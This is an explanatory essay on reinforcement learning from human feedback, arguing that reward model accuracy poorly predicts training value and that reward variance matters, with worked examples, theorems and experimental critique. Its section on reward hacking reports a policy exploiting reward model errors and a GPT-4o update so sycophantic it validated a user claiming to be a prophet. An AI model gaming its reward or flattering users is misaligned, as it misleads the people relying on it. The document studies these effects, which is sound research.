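# Reward model accuracy and its value as a training signal

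## How a reward model trains a language model, and what its accuracy measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a rule, such as whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and helpful. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers rank reward models mostly by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. But several research groups have found that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a better language model.

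*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011 to infer an objective from comparisons of behaviour instead of numerical rewards. The survey also points out that splitting the work into a reward model and a separate training step lets developers evaluate the reward model without training any language model. Accuracy benchmarks are possible because reward models can be evaluated this way.

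### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow users' requests, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. In the last step, the language model is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over its possible answers to a prompt.

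Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the whole answer into one number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers to people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

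Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 0.1 gives 52%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the collected comparisons. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. A pair in the right order still contributes some loss, which shrinks as the score gap widens, so fitting depends on the size of score differences as well as their sign.

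The formula also assumes that one score per answer can represent people's preferences. If A outscores B and B outscores C, then A must outscore C, even if people comparing A and C directly would prefer C. The same score has to reflect clarity, correctness and tone. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

### From scores to a trained policy

Developers would like to raise the ground truth reward, the true quality of the answers, but they can rarely measure it directly. Training therefore uses the reward model's score as a proxy reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard objective, averaged over the training prompts, as

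$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point: it is the average, over answers the policy now gives, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. An answer whose probability has gone from 0.1 to 0.5 enters that average as $\log 5$, about 1.6, and a policy that has not changed at all has a divergence of zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The penalty helps preserve what the model learned earlier, and it limits how far the policy can go in pursuit of a flawed score.

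Policy gradient methods train the policy on the reward model's scores. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes each answer more or less probable according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, so the update pushes toward the top answer three times as strongly as toward the runner-up. If all four scored 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt, however good the answers were.

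The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they restrain the update:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward still to come at each token (a word or piece of a word), and measures the advantage against that prediction. It also clips the update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the favoured direction, the objective goes flat, so a single batch of answers cannot drag the policy far.
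- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without the extra network. It samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others, so the answer at 0.8 in the example has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, also compares answers within a group and keeps PPO's clipping. It divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which turns the 0.3 in the example into about 1.3. As Lambert notes, the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores barely vary.

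A reward model can be used without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from ordinary ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a simple formula for the divergence, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence for a comparable gain in score.

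Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It uses fixed pairs of chosen and rejected answers and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting policy as the reference. An implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, takes the place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\beta$ has the same role as $\lambda$ above. The policy does not write new answers to be scored during training.

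For some tasks, a simple program can replace the learned score. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can check whether its final answer is 77 and assign a reward of 1 or 0. For programming tasks, unit tests can check the code the model writes. Rewards from such automatic checks are called verifiable rewards, and training on them has become the main way to improve models at mathematics and code. This training uses the same policy gradient algorithms as RLHF.

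### What accuracy measures

In its basic form, accuracy is measured on pairs of answers. For a given prompt, Razin and colleagues define it as the probability, over pairs drawn from some distribution, that the difference between the reward model's scores has the same sign as the ground truth difference. A reward model that assigns scores at random gets 50%. Under this definition, a tie in the model's scores counts as an error whenever the ground truth rates the two answers differently. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instead gives a tie half a point, so a model that gives every answer the same score also gets 50%.

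Some benchmarks use sets larger than pairs. In most *RewardBench 2* tasks (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and succeeds only if the correct answer gets the top score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Percentages from the two formats are not directly comparable. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would get three independent comparisons in a row right only about 51% of the time. The real figure should be somewhat higher, since all three comparisons share the correct answer's score. So 70% on sets of four can be a better result than 80% on pairs.

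A reward model's accuracy also depends on where the answers come from. On-policy accuracy uses answers from the policy being trained. Off-policy accuracy uses answers from other models, and public benchmarks normally have to measure this kind. Reward models can rank differently on the two. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models for one small policy, Pythia-2.8B, and varied the source of the training pairs. The reward model trained only on the policy's own answers reached 66.0% on-policy and 63.0% off-policy. The one trained only on other models' answers, from a public dataset called UltraFeedback, reached 58.7% on-policy and 76.2% off-policy. A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would put this second model 13 points ahead, even though it is less accurate on the policy's own answers, which are the ones it would score during training.

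On-policy accuracy also changes during training, because the policy changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* gives a recent example from an unusual setting, in which the policy writes proposals for improving a language model and a second model predicts how well they will work. Early in training, a fixed predictor gave feedback about as good as the full method's, but it became less reliable as the proposals changed.

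In all of these versions, accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A reward model that scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 is perfectly accurate, and so is one that scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. Best-of-N selects the same answer with either model, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. In policy gradient, however, the best answer has an advantage of 0.4 under the first model and 0.001 under the second, so a policy trained with the second will hardly change unless the algorithm rescales the scores. The two models differ in reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over the answers a given policy is likely to produce.

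Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this is a flaw in the benchmarks, because some wrong orderings do no harm in training and a few help.

### Reward hacking, and judges that stand in for people

Errors in a reward model matter more in training than in grading, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates. In reward hacking, the policy exploits these errors to earn high proxy reward for poor answers. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that left the model so sycophantic that it validated a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. He adds that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the ground truth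 reward stalls or falls.

To observe overoptimization, researchers need the ground truth reward at many points during training, and human labels in that quantity are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They treated its scores as the ground truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized policies against them. Since the 6-billion-parameter model can score any answer at almost no cost, they could plot true and proxy reward side by side throughout training. Razin and colleagues do the same with ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, and much of the controlled evidence on accuracy depends on this method.

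A simulated judge leaves out much of what makes human preferences hard to learn. Gao and colleagues' judge always marks the answer it scores higher as better, so its labels have none of the inconsistency of human ones. People disagree with each other, and Lambert points out that one person's preferences can shift while labelling many examples. A simulated judge also gives each answer a single fixed score, which is the form of preference that a reward model assumes. The judge is itself a language model trained on comparisons, and may share weaknesses with the reward models under test. If a policy finds a style of answer that both score too highly, the experiment counts it as an improvement. These experiments can therefore show how training responds to a known gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's, but not whether people would like the resulting answers, or how large the gap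 is between a reward model's scores and human opinion.

Benchmarks rank reward models by accuracy, but a reward model's purpose is to produce a good policy. Malik and colleagues themselves warn that choosing the highest scorer on a benchmark does not ensure a good model after RLHF. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with comparable benchmark accuracy had opposite effects on the same policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the relation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance as poorly understood. How well does a reward model's accuracy predict the performance of the policy it trains, and what else does useful training need?

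## Proofs that an accurate reward model can still teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove this by asking how long policy gradient takes to raise the ground truth reward by a chosen amount. The time depends on reward variance, and accuracy does not determine reward variance. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$ whose average score on the policy's answers is $\bar r(x)$, the definition is

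$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big]$$

The inner bracket is the advantage, so reward variance is the average squared advantage. It also has a pairwise form, with $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Variance, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of score differences and not on their sign. Flipping the sign of every score makes a perfectly accurate reward model rank every pair wrongly but leaves its variance unchanged. Variance also depends on how often the policy produces each answer, so a huge gap between two answers' scores adds almost nothing if the policy produces one of them once in a million attempts.

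### Why low variance flattens the landscape

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The algebra is simplest for a tabular policy, an idealized policy in which every complete answer has its own logit $\theta_y$. Raise one answer's logit by a small amount $\varepsilon$. That answer gains about $\varepsilon\,\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ in probability, and the other answers lose the same total in proportion to their own probabilities. The effect on the average reward works out to

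$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

which is the answer's probability times its advantage. A rare answer gets a small push even if its score is excellent, because the policy hardly ever writes it. A common answer gets a small push if its score is close to average. When variance is low, every answer is either rare or close to average. One line of algebra confirms it. Since $\pi(y)^2 \le \pi(y)$,

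$$\|\nabla \bar r\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2 (r(y)-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y) (r(y)-\bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}$$

and the gradient can never be longer than the standard deviation of the scores. The average score itself does not enter the bound. A policy whose likely answers are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose likely answers are all excellent.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the longer proof required for real language models, which write one token at a time and share their parameters across all answers. For rewards between −1 and 1, it bounds the gradient on a prompt by $6LJ \cdot \mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$, where $L$ is the answer length in tokens and $J$ measures how strongly the parameters can move the logits. The proof separates answers whose scores are within $c$ of the average from the rest. The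 answers within $c$ contribute at most $2LJc$, because their scores barely differ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the other answers have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ\,\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c = \mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ makes the two contributions sum to the bound.

The 2023 paper also shows that PPO's gradient vanishes in the same way. Adam, the standard optimizer, does not fix this, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, and a low-variance prompt still contributes almost nothing next to the others. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on good answers, does not have the problem. On GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, Razin and colleagues found that three datasets contained many prompts with nearly constant scores and a poor average, and reinforcement learning hardly improved the policy on them.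 Higher learning rates, temperature changes and a bonus for varied output did not help. A short round of supervised fine-tuning did, by spreading the policy over answers of differing quality. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

### Three answers and two reward models

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt, and their true qualities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model B puts the middle answer above the best one, so it ranks only two of the three pairs correctly.

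| Answer | Probability | A's score | Probability × advantage under A | B's score | Probability × advantage under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.0047 | 0.2 | −0.1656 |
| Middle | 0.39 | 0.51 | +0.0008 | 0.9 | +0.1654 |
| Best | 0.01 | 0.90 | +0.0039 | 0.5 | +0.0002 |

A's average score is 0.508, with a variance of about 0.0016. B's average is 0.476, with a variance of about 0.116, which is about 73 times as large. A clearly separates the best answer from the rest, but the policy produces that answer only 1% of the time, and A's scores are almost constant across the answers it produces the other 99% of the time. The gradient under B is about 38 times as large as under A.

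B's gradient points almost entirely from the worst answer to the middle one. That is a real improvement, since the policy currently gives the worst answer most of the time. With exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty, the policy's true quality starts at 0.26 and reaches 0.45 after about 9 units of training time under B. Under A it takes about 170. But B's policy then levels off near 0.5, the quality of the middle answer. A's policy passes that level a little later than time 170 and carries on towards 0.9. If training stops at time 50, the less accurate reward model has produced the better policy, and if it stops at time 500, the accurate one has. (B's wrong ordering of the top two answers does little harm early on; *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* builds a whole classification of errors on cases like this.)

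### The three theorems

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once the policy begins to move. The main technical advance in the 2025 paper is to rule that out. Razin and colleagues show that the variance can grow no faster than a constant times $\mathrm{Var}^{4/3}$, so the lower it is, the more slowly it can recover. Solving that inequality gives Theorem 1. For any reward function, including the ground truth, the time $t_\gamma$ until its average on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$ satisfies

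$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the reward model's variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, and $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient. $J$ is now the parameters' largest influence on the logits during training. The theorem covers any policy that produces tokens through a softmax. It assumes exact gradients and an infinitely small learning rate.

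With this exponent, a thousandfold cut in variance raises the minimum time only tenfold. (For tabular policies, the paper proves a stronger exponent of −1/2.) The constant is tiny. With answers of up to 512 tokens, the limit in the paper's experiments, $8L^2$ is about 2 million, so the formula shows how the minimum time scales but can't be used to predict a number of training steps. Because the formula gives only a minimum, high variance does not guarantee fast training, although low variance does guarantee slow training.

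Theorem 2 proves that for any initial tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the ground truth reward on a prompt takes arbitrarily long to rise by $\gamma$. For the same prompt, there is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$ under which the same rise takes a time of order $1/\pi(y^\gamma)$, provided the KL coefficient is small. Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers, and $y^\gamma$ is any answer whose ground truth reward exceeds the policy's current average by more than $\gamma$.

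In the construction, the slow model ranks every answer correctly, but its scores all lie between 0 and $1/T$, where $T$ can be as large as you like. The fast model gives $y^\gamma$ a score of 1 and all the other answers scores close to zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers there are 499,500 pairs, and the fast model can get only the 999 pairs that include $y^\gamma$ right, which is 0.2%. Those 999 pairs contain everything the policy needs to improve by $\gamma$. The fast model can therefore be wrong about nearly every pair and still teach quickly, because it ranks a good answer first and its mistakes concern the order of answers that training will abandon anyway.

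The full version of the theorem allows almost any pair of accuracies for the two models, so it gives no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. At almost every level of accuracy, some teach quickly and others slowly.

The slow model's scores fall in a narrow range, and with exact gradients, multiplying them by $T$ would fix the slow learning. But the paper also describes a variant that rescaling does not fix, in which the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the likely answers and a high score to an unlikely one. Model A in the example is of this kind. Even with both models' scores stretched to fill the range from 0 to 1, A's variance is 0.010, against 0.236 for B.

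According to Theorem 3, which reward model teaches faster depends on the policy. In its setup, there are two good answers, P and Q. One reward model gives +1 to P and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for Q. Two policies have the same average quality, but the first often writes P and almost never Q, and the second does the reverse. Each policy improves in bounded time with the reward model that rewards the answer it often writes, and arbitrarily slowly with the other. The assumptions are again a tabular policy, exact gradients and a small KL coefficient. If the theorem also holds for real models, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

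### The experiments

To test whether the theory holds for ordinary training, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using ArmoRM as the simulated judge. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, with about 33,000 for training reward models and about 8,300 for training the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy pairs. A sixth was a copy of the judge with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts, which keeps the order of the scores on those prompts but removes nearly all of their spread. The seventh reward function was the judge itself.

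| Reward function | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Judge, squeezed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

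Before measuring variance, they put all the reward functions on one scale by dividing each function's scores by the standard deviation of those scores over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. Each function's total variance is then 1, and the table gives the share that lies between answers to the same prompt. The judge's share is 0.256, so about three quarters of its variance lies between prompts. Policy gradient cannot use that part, because the advantage subtracts each prompt's average score.

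Training with the altered judge raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, at least one reward model trained to imitate the ground truth raised the true reward more than the judge, which was the ground truth itself. Over six epochs, however, the gains from the trained reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward under such a model can start to fall. Training with the accurate reward functions also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

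After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.507 for off-policy accuracy and −0.283 for on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940. Variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward. These results fit the theory, in which variance determines how fast the policy increases the proxy reward and accuracy determines how much of that increase carries over to the true reward.

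The other test used four public reward models and six policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, with up to about 3 billion parameters. The reward models scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score, but it had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward for all six policies. It never produced the largest gain in true reward, and for four policies it produced the smallest. Its on-policy accuracy was 64% to 68%, compared with 70% to 76% for the others. A reward model with high variance but too little accuracy moves the policy quickly in a poor direction.

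The best reward model changed with the policy, as Theorem 3 suggests. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest benchmark score, was best for four policies. But for Llama-3.2-1B with supervised fine-tuning, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave a true gain of 0.320 against GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's 0.278, although its benchmark score was 16 points lower. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the smaller gain, 0.097 against 0.124. Some of the other leads are within the error bars. On Pythia-1B, for example, the top two reward models gave gains of 0.176 and 0.173.

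### How well the experiments support the theory

The correlations are based on very few points. There were seven reward functions, but the published rank correlations have values that are possible with six items and not with seven, so the calculation apparently left out the judge. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the headline figure of 0.834 is only slightly above that.

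One of the six points is the altered judge, which the researchers built to have low variance and perfect accuracy. Including it raises the correlation for variance and lowers the correlation for accuracy, and the researchers say that the correlation for accuracy is negative partly for this reason. Without the altered judge, the main experiment would provide no way to distinguish variance from on-policy accuracy, because the five trained reward models rank in the same order on both measures.

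The altered judge gives almost no signal on half the prompts. On the other half, its average variance is about 0.22, close to the unaltered judge's 0.256. Training with it is therefore much like training with the unaltered judge on half the prompts, so the slower progress is unsurprising. Shrinking the variance equally on every prompt would not have worked as a test, because the normalization would have undone it. The paper reports similar trends with other percentages and factors. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists when someone builds it in, but not whether reward models trained in the usual way ever combine high accuracy with very low variance. The four public ones did not.

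The relation was also weaker everywhere else the authors tried it. These are the correlations with the gain in true reward after one epoch:

| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (main experiment) | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
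| Pythia-1B, different judge | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance alone predicts the true gain poorly in the last four rows. The average of variance and accuracy predicts it well in three of them. In the remaining row, the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances (0.685 to 0.755), so differences in variance could explain little.

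For the different normalization, the researchers divided each reward function by the square root of its average variance, which gives all of them the same average variance at the start and hence the same minimum time under Theorem 1. Yet the variances from the original scale still had a correlation of 0.936 with the gain in proxy reward. So something that accompanies variance must also affect the gain. It may be how evenly a model's variance is spread over the prompts, which an average doesn't show.

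The simplest remedy is to multiply all rewards by a constant $c$, which raises the variance by a factor of $c^2$. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the trends, and they point to sampling noise as the reason. Real training estimates the gradient from a few answers per prompt (two in these runs). When the true gradient is close to zero, the estimate is mostly noise, and a larger scale amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Adam is another reason to expect little effect, since it largely cancels any factor common to the whole batch. It does not cancel differences in scale between prompts, or between the reward and the KL penalty.

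### Does GRPO's division solve the problem?

In theory, GRPO fully corrects for a squeezed reward model by dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. If the scores on a prompt shrink by a factor of 1,000, so does their standard deviation, and the divided advantages stay the same. The slow model constructed for Theorem 2 and the altered judge would therefore each teach as fast as their unsqueezed versions.

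Dividing each model's pushes by its standard deviation closes only part of the gap between A and B. Model A's pushes, divided by 0.040, become −0.119, +0.021 and +0.099. Once B's are divided by 0.340, the gradient under B is 4.4 times as long as under A, down from 38 times. The rest of the gap remains because the best answer is rare, and rescaling scores does not make a policy write it more often.

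In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as an adaptive step size. They consider rewards of 0 or 1, with one correct answer per question. On a question that the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, and they show that the curvature of the objective is small wherever this variance is small. Larger steps are safe there, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger. They prove a faster convergence bound for policy gradient with this division than without it whenever the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, stays below 0.4 (its maximum is 0.5). The proof assumes that gradients are exact and that training on one question does not affect the others.

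Their bounds show that the undivided gradient is at most proportional to the variance and the divided one is at most proportional to the standard deviation, which still goes to zero. For a question that the policy gets right once in 10,000 attempts, the division raises the gradient from about 0.0001 to about 0.01. Ge and colleagues compared training runs on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, dividing separately for each prompt beat both no division and a single division for the whole batch. At 7 billion parameters, they could not distinguish the three statistically.

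The calculations above assume exact averages over the policy's answers. A real group might contain eight answers, and in the three-answer example 92% of such groups would not include the best one. In those groups, A's scores are all 0.50 or 0.51, and B's are all 0.2 or 0.9. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that when a group contains just two reward values, the divided advantages depend only on the fraction of answers that received each value. A and B therefore produce identical updates in 92% of groups, and both push the policy towards the middle answer. GRPO speeds up training with A mainly through these shared updates.

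With two answers per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. The size of the gap, which variance measures, then does not affect the update.

This is a problem when the gap is mostly error. Suppose a reward model's error on the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true difference is 0.01, the model orders the pair correctly about 58% of the time, and if it is 0.5, almost always. Without the division, the near-tie typically moves the policy less than a tenth as much as the clear case. With the division and two answers per prompt, both cases count equally, so the policy takes full-size steps on near-ties even though the model orders them wrongly about 42% of the time.

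Researchers have seen this happen in practice. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes it in image generation, where reward models give nearly the same score to similar images of one prompt. The division blows up the tiny differences into what the paper calls an "illusory advantage", and the image model learns to exploit them. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses language model agents that receive a small extra reward on top of the reward for success. When every attempt in a group fails, the extra reward is the only thing that varies, and the division enlarges it to the size of a normal advantage. Training can collapse as a result. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites two remedies from that work: removing the division, and dropping the groups in which all attempts fail. (Exactly equal scores, which arise mostly with pass-or-fail rewards, still give no update.)

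With the division, low variance doesn't have to slow training, but it can lead to fast training on noise. The result depends on whether the reward model's small score differences are correct, and therefore on how accurately it ranks close pairs of the policy's own answers.

Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models and two answers per prompt. On Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance now produced the largest true gain, 0.131. Another reward model with the same on-policy accuracy, 70.0%, produced about half that gain, 0.067. Since these updates used little more than the order of each pair, the difference must come largely from which pairs each reward model got wrong. On the supervised fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the results for all four reward models were within each other's error bars. The seven-function experiment used only RLOO, so it didn't test the squeezed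 judge under GRPO. By the argument above, training with the squeezed judge should be about as fast as with the original.

### Follow-up work

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a training method in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*. For each group of answers, they replace the reward model's scores with new ones that have the largest possible variance, while keeping the same average and allowed range and never reversing the order of two answers. They prove that the solution always puts some answers at the top of the range and some at the bottom, with at most one value in between. They report markedly more efficient training than with ordinary GRPO, and suggest that their result helps explain why simple rule-based rewards work well.

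For example, if four equally likely answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the allowed range is 0 to 1, the new scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the variance rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The order survives only weakly, since the top two answers now tie and so do the bottom two. If the original order was right, accuracy has dropped from 100% to 67% under the definition that counts such ties as errors. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 become −1, −1, +1 and +1, which have the same overall size as before. The method therefore probably speeds up training by distributing credit differently among the answers, since larger steps alone cannot explain the speedup. The result is encouraging for coarse rewards, but it supports the variance theory less than it first appears to.

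Theorem 1 limits how fast training can go when reward variance is low. *MMR1* (2025), on models that reason about images and text, contains a theorem that expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance, which guarantees some progress when variance is high. The paper extends the theorem to GRPO and uses it to choose training prompts. But the theorem guarantees improvement only in the reward used for training, so it is consistent with RM-Gemma-2B's large proxy gains and small true ones. In *Learning from Failures* (2026), the gain over supervised fine-tuning also rose with reward variance in small experiments with simple policies, as the paper's theory predicts. None of these papers repeats the seven-function comparison with larger policies or more reward models, so the evidence that variance predicts true quality still comes mainly from the original experiments.

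### Why best-of-N is different

Best-of-N sampling doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't matter how far the top answer's reward exceeds the others'. Razin and colleagues prove in one step that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal here for any given policy and N, because it always selects the truly best answer in the sample.

In the three-answer example with N = 16, reward model A selects answers with an average true quality of about 0.56, and B selects answers with an average of about 0.50, because B picks the middle answer whenever one is available. A has this advantage from the first query, without a long wait for training. The advantage is modest because A can select the best answer only if the policy generates it, and only 15% of samples of 16 contain it.

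## Which reward errors harm training, which do nothing and which help

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as one error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by a Princeton team that includes Razin, analyzes how individual errors affect training. Some slow the policy's progress or push it toward worse answers, some have almost no effect, and some help it reach the best answers sooner than correct scores would. The effect depends mainly on how often the policy gives the misscored answer and how that answer's score compares with the average score of the policy's answers.

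### How an answer gains probability

The analysis uses a linear softmax policy. Each answer $y$ has a fixed list of features $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product of those features with the trainable parameters $\theta$. With exact gradients and very small steps, training changes the logit at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle \phi(y), \theta \rangle = \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y) \rangle$$

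where $A(y)$ is the answer's advantage under the proxy reward. The left-hand term is the familiar push, probability times advantage. The sum adds the pull of the other answers. When training pushes some answer $z$ up or down, every answer with overlapping features moves with it. If no two answers overlap and all feature vectors have length 1, the sum disappears and the policy behaves like the tabular one in the previous section. The categories below assume this simple case until similarity comes in.

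Probabilities add up to 1, so an answer's probability rises only if its logit rises faster than logits do on average, with each answer weighted by its probability. An answer can therefore become less likely even while its logit is rising.

The theory covers only one prompt, so it leaves out how an error on one prompt can affect answers to another. This can happen in a real language model because prompts share parameters and the features themselves change during training.

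### Errors with almost no effect

An incorrect score is usually harmless if it is below the policy's starting average. Suppose that average is 0.5, and a poor answer that deserves 0.1 gets 0.3. Its advantage is negative with either score. Under exact gradients and no KL penalty, the average never falls, so the advantage stays negative throughout training and the answer generally gains no probability. If the reward model scores the best answer below average, however, training will suppress it.

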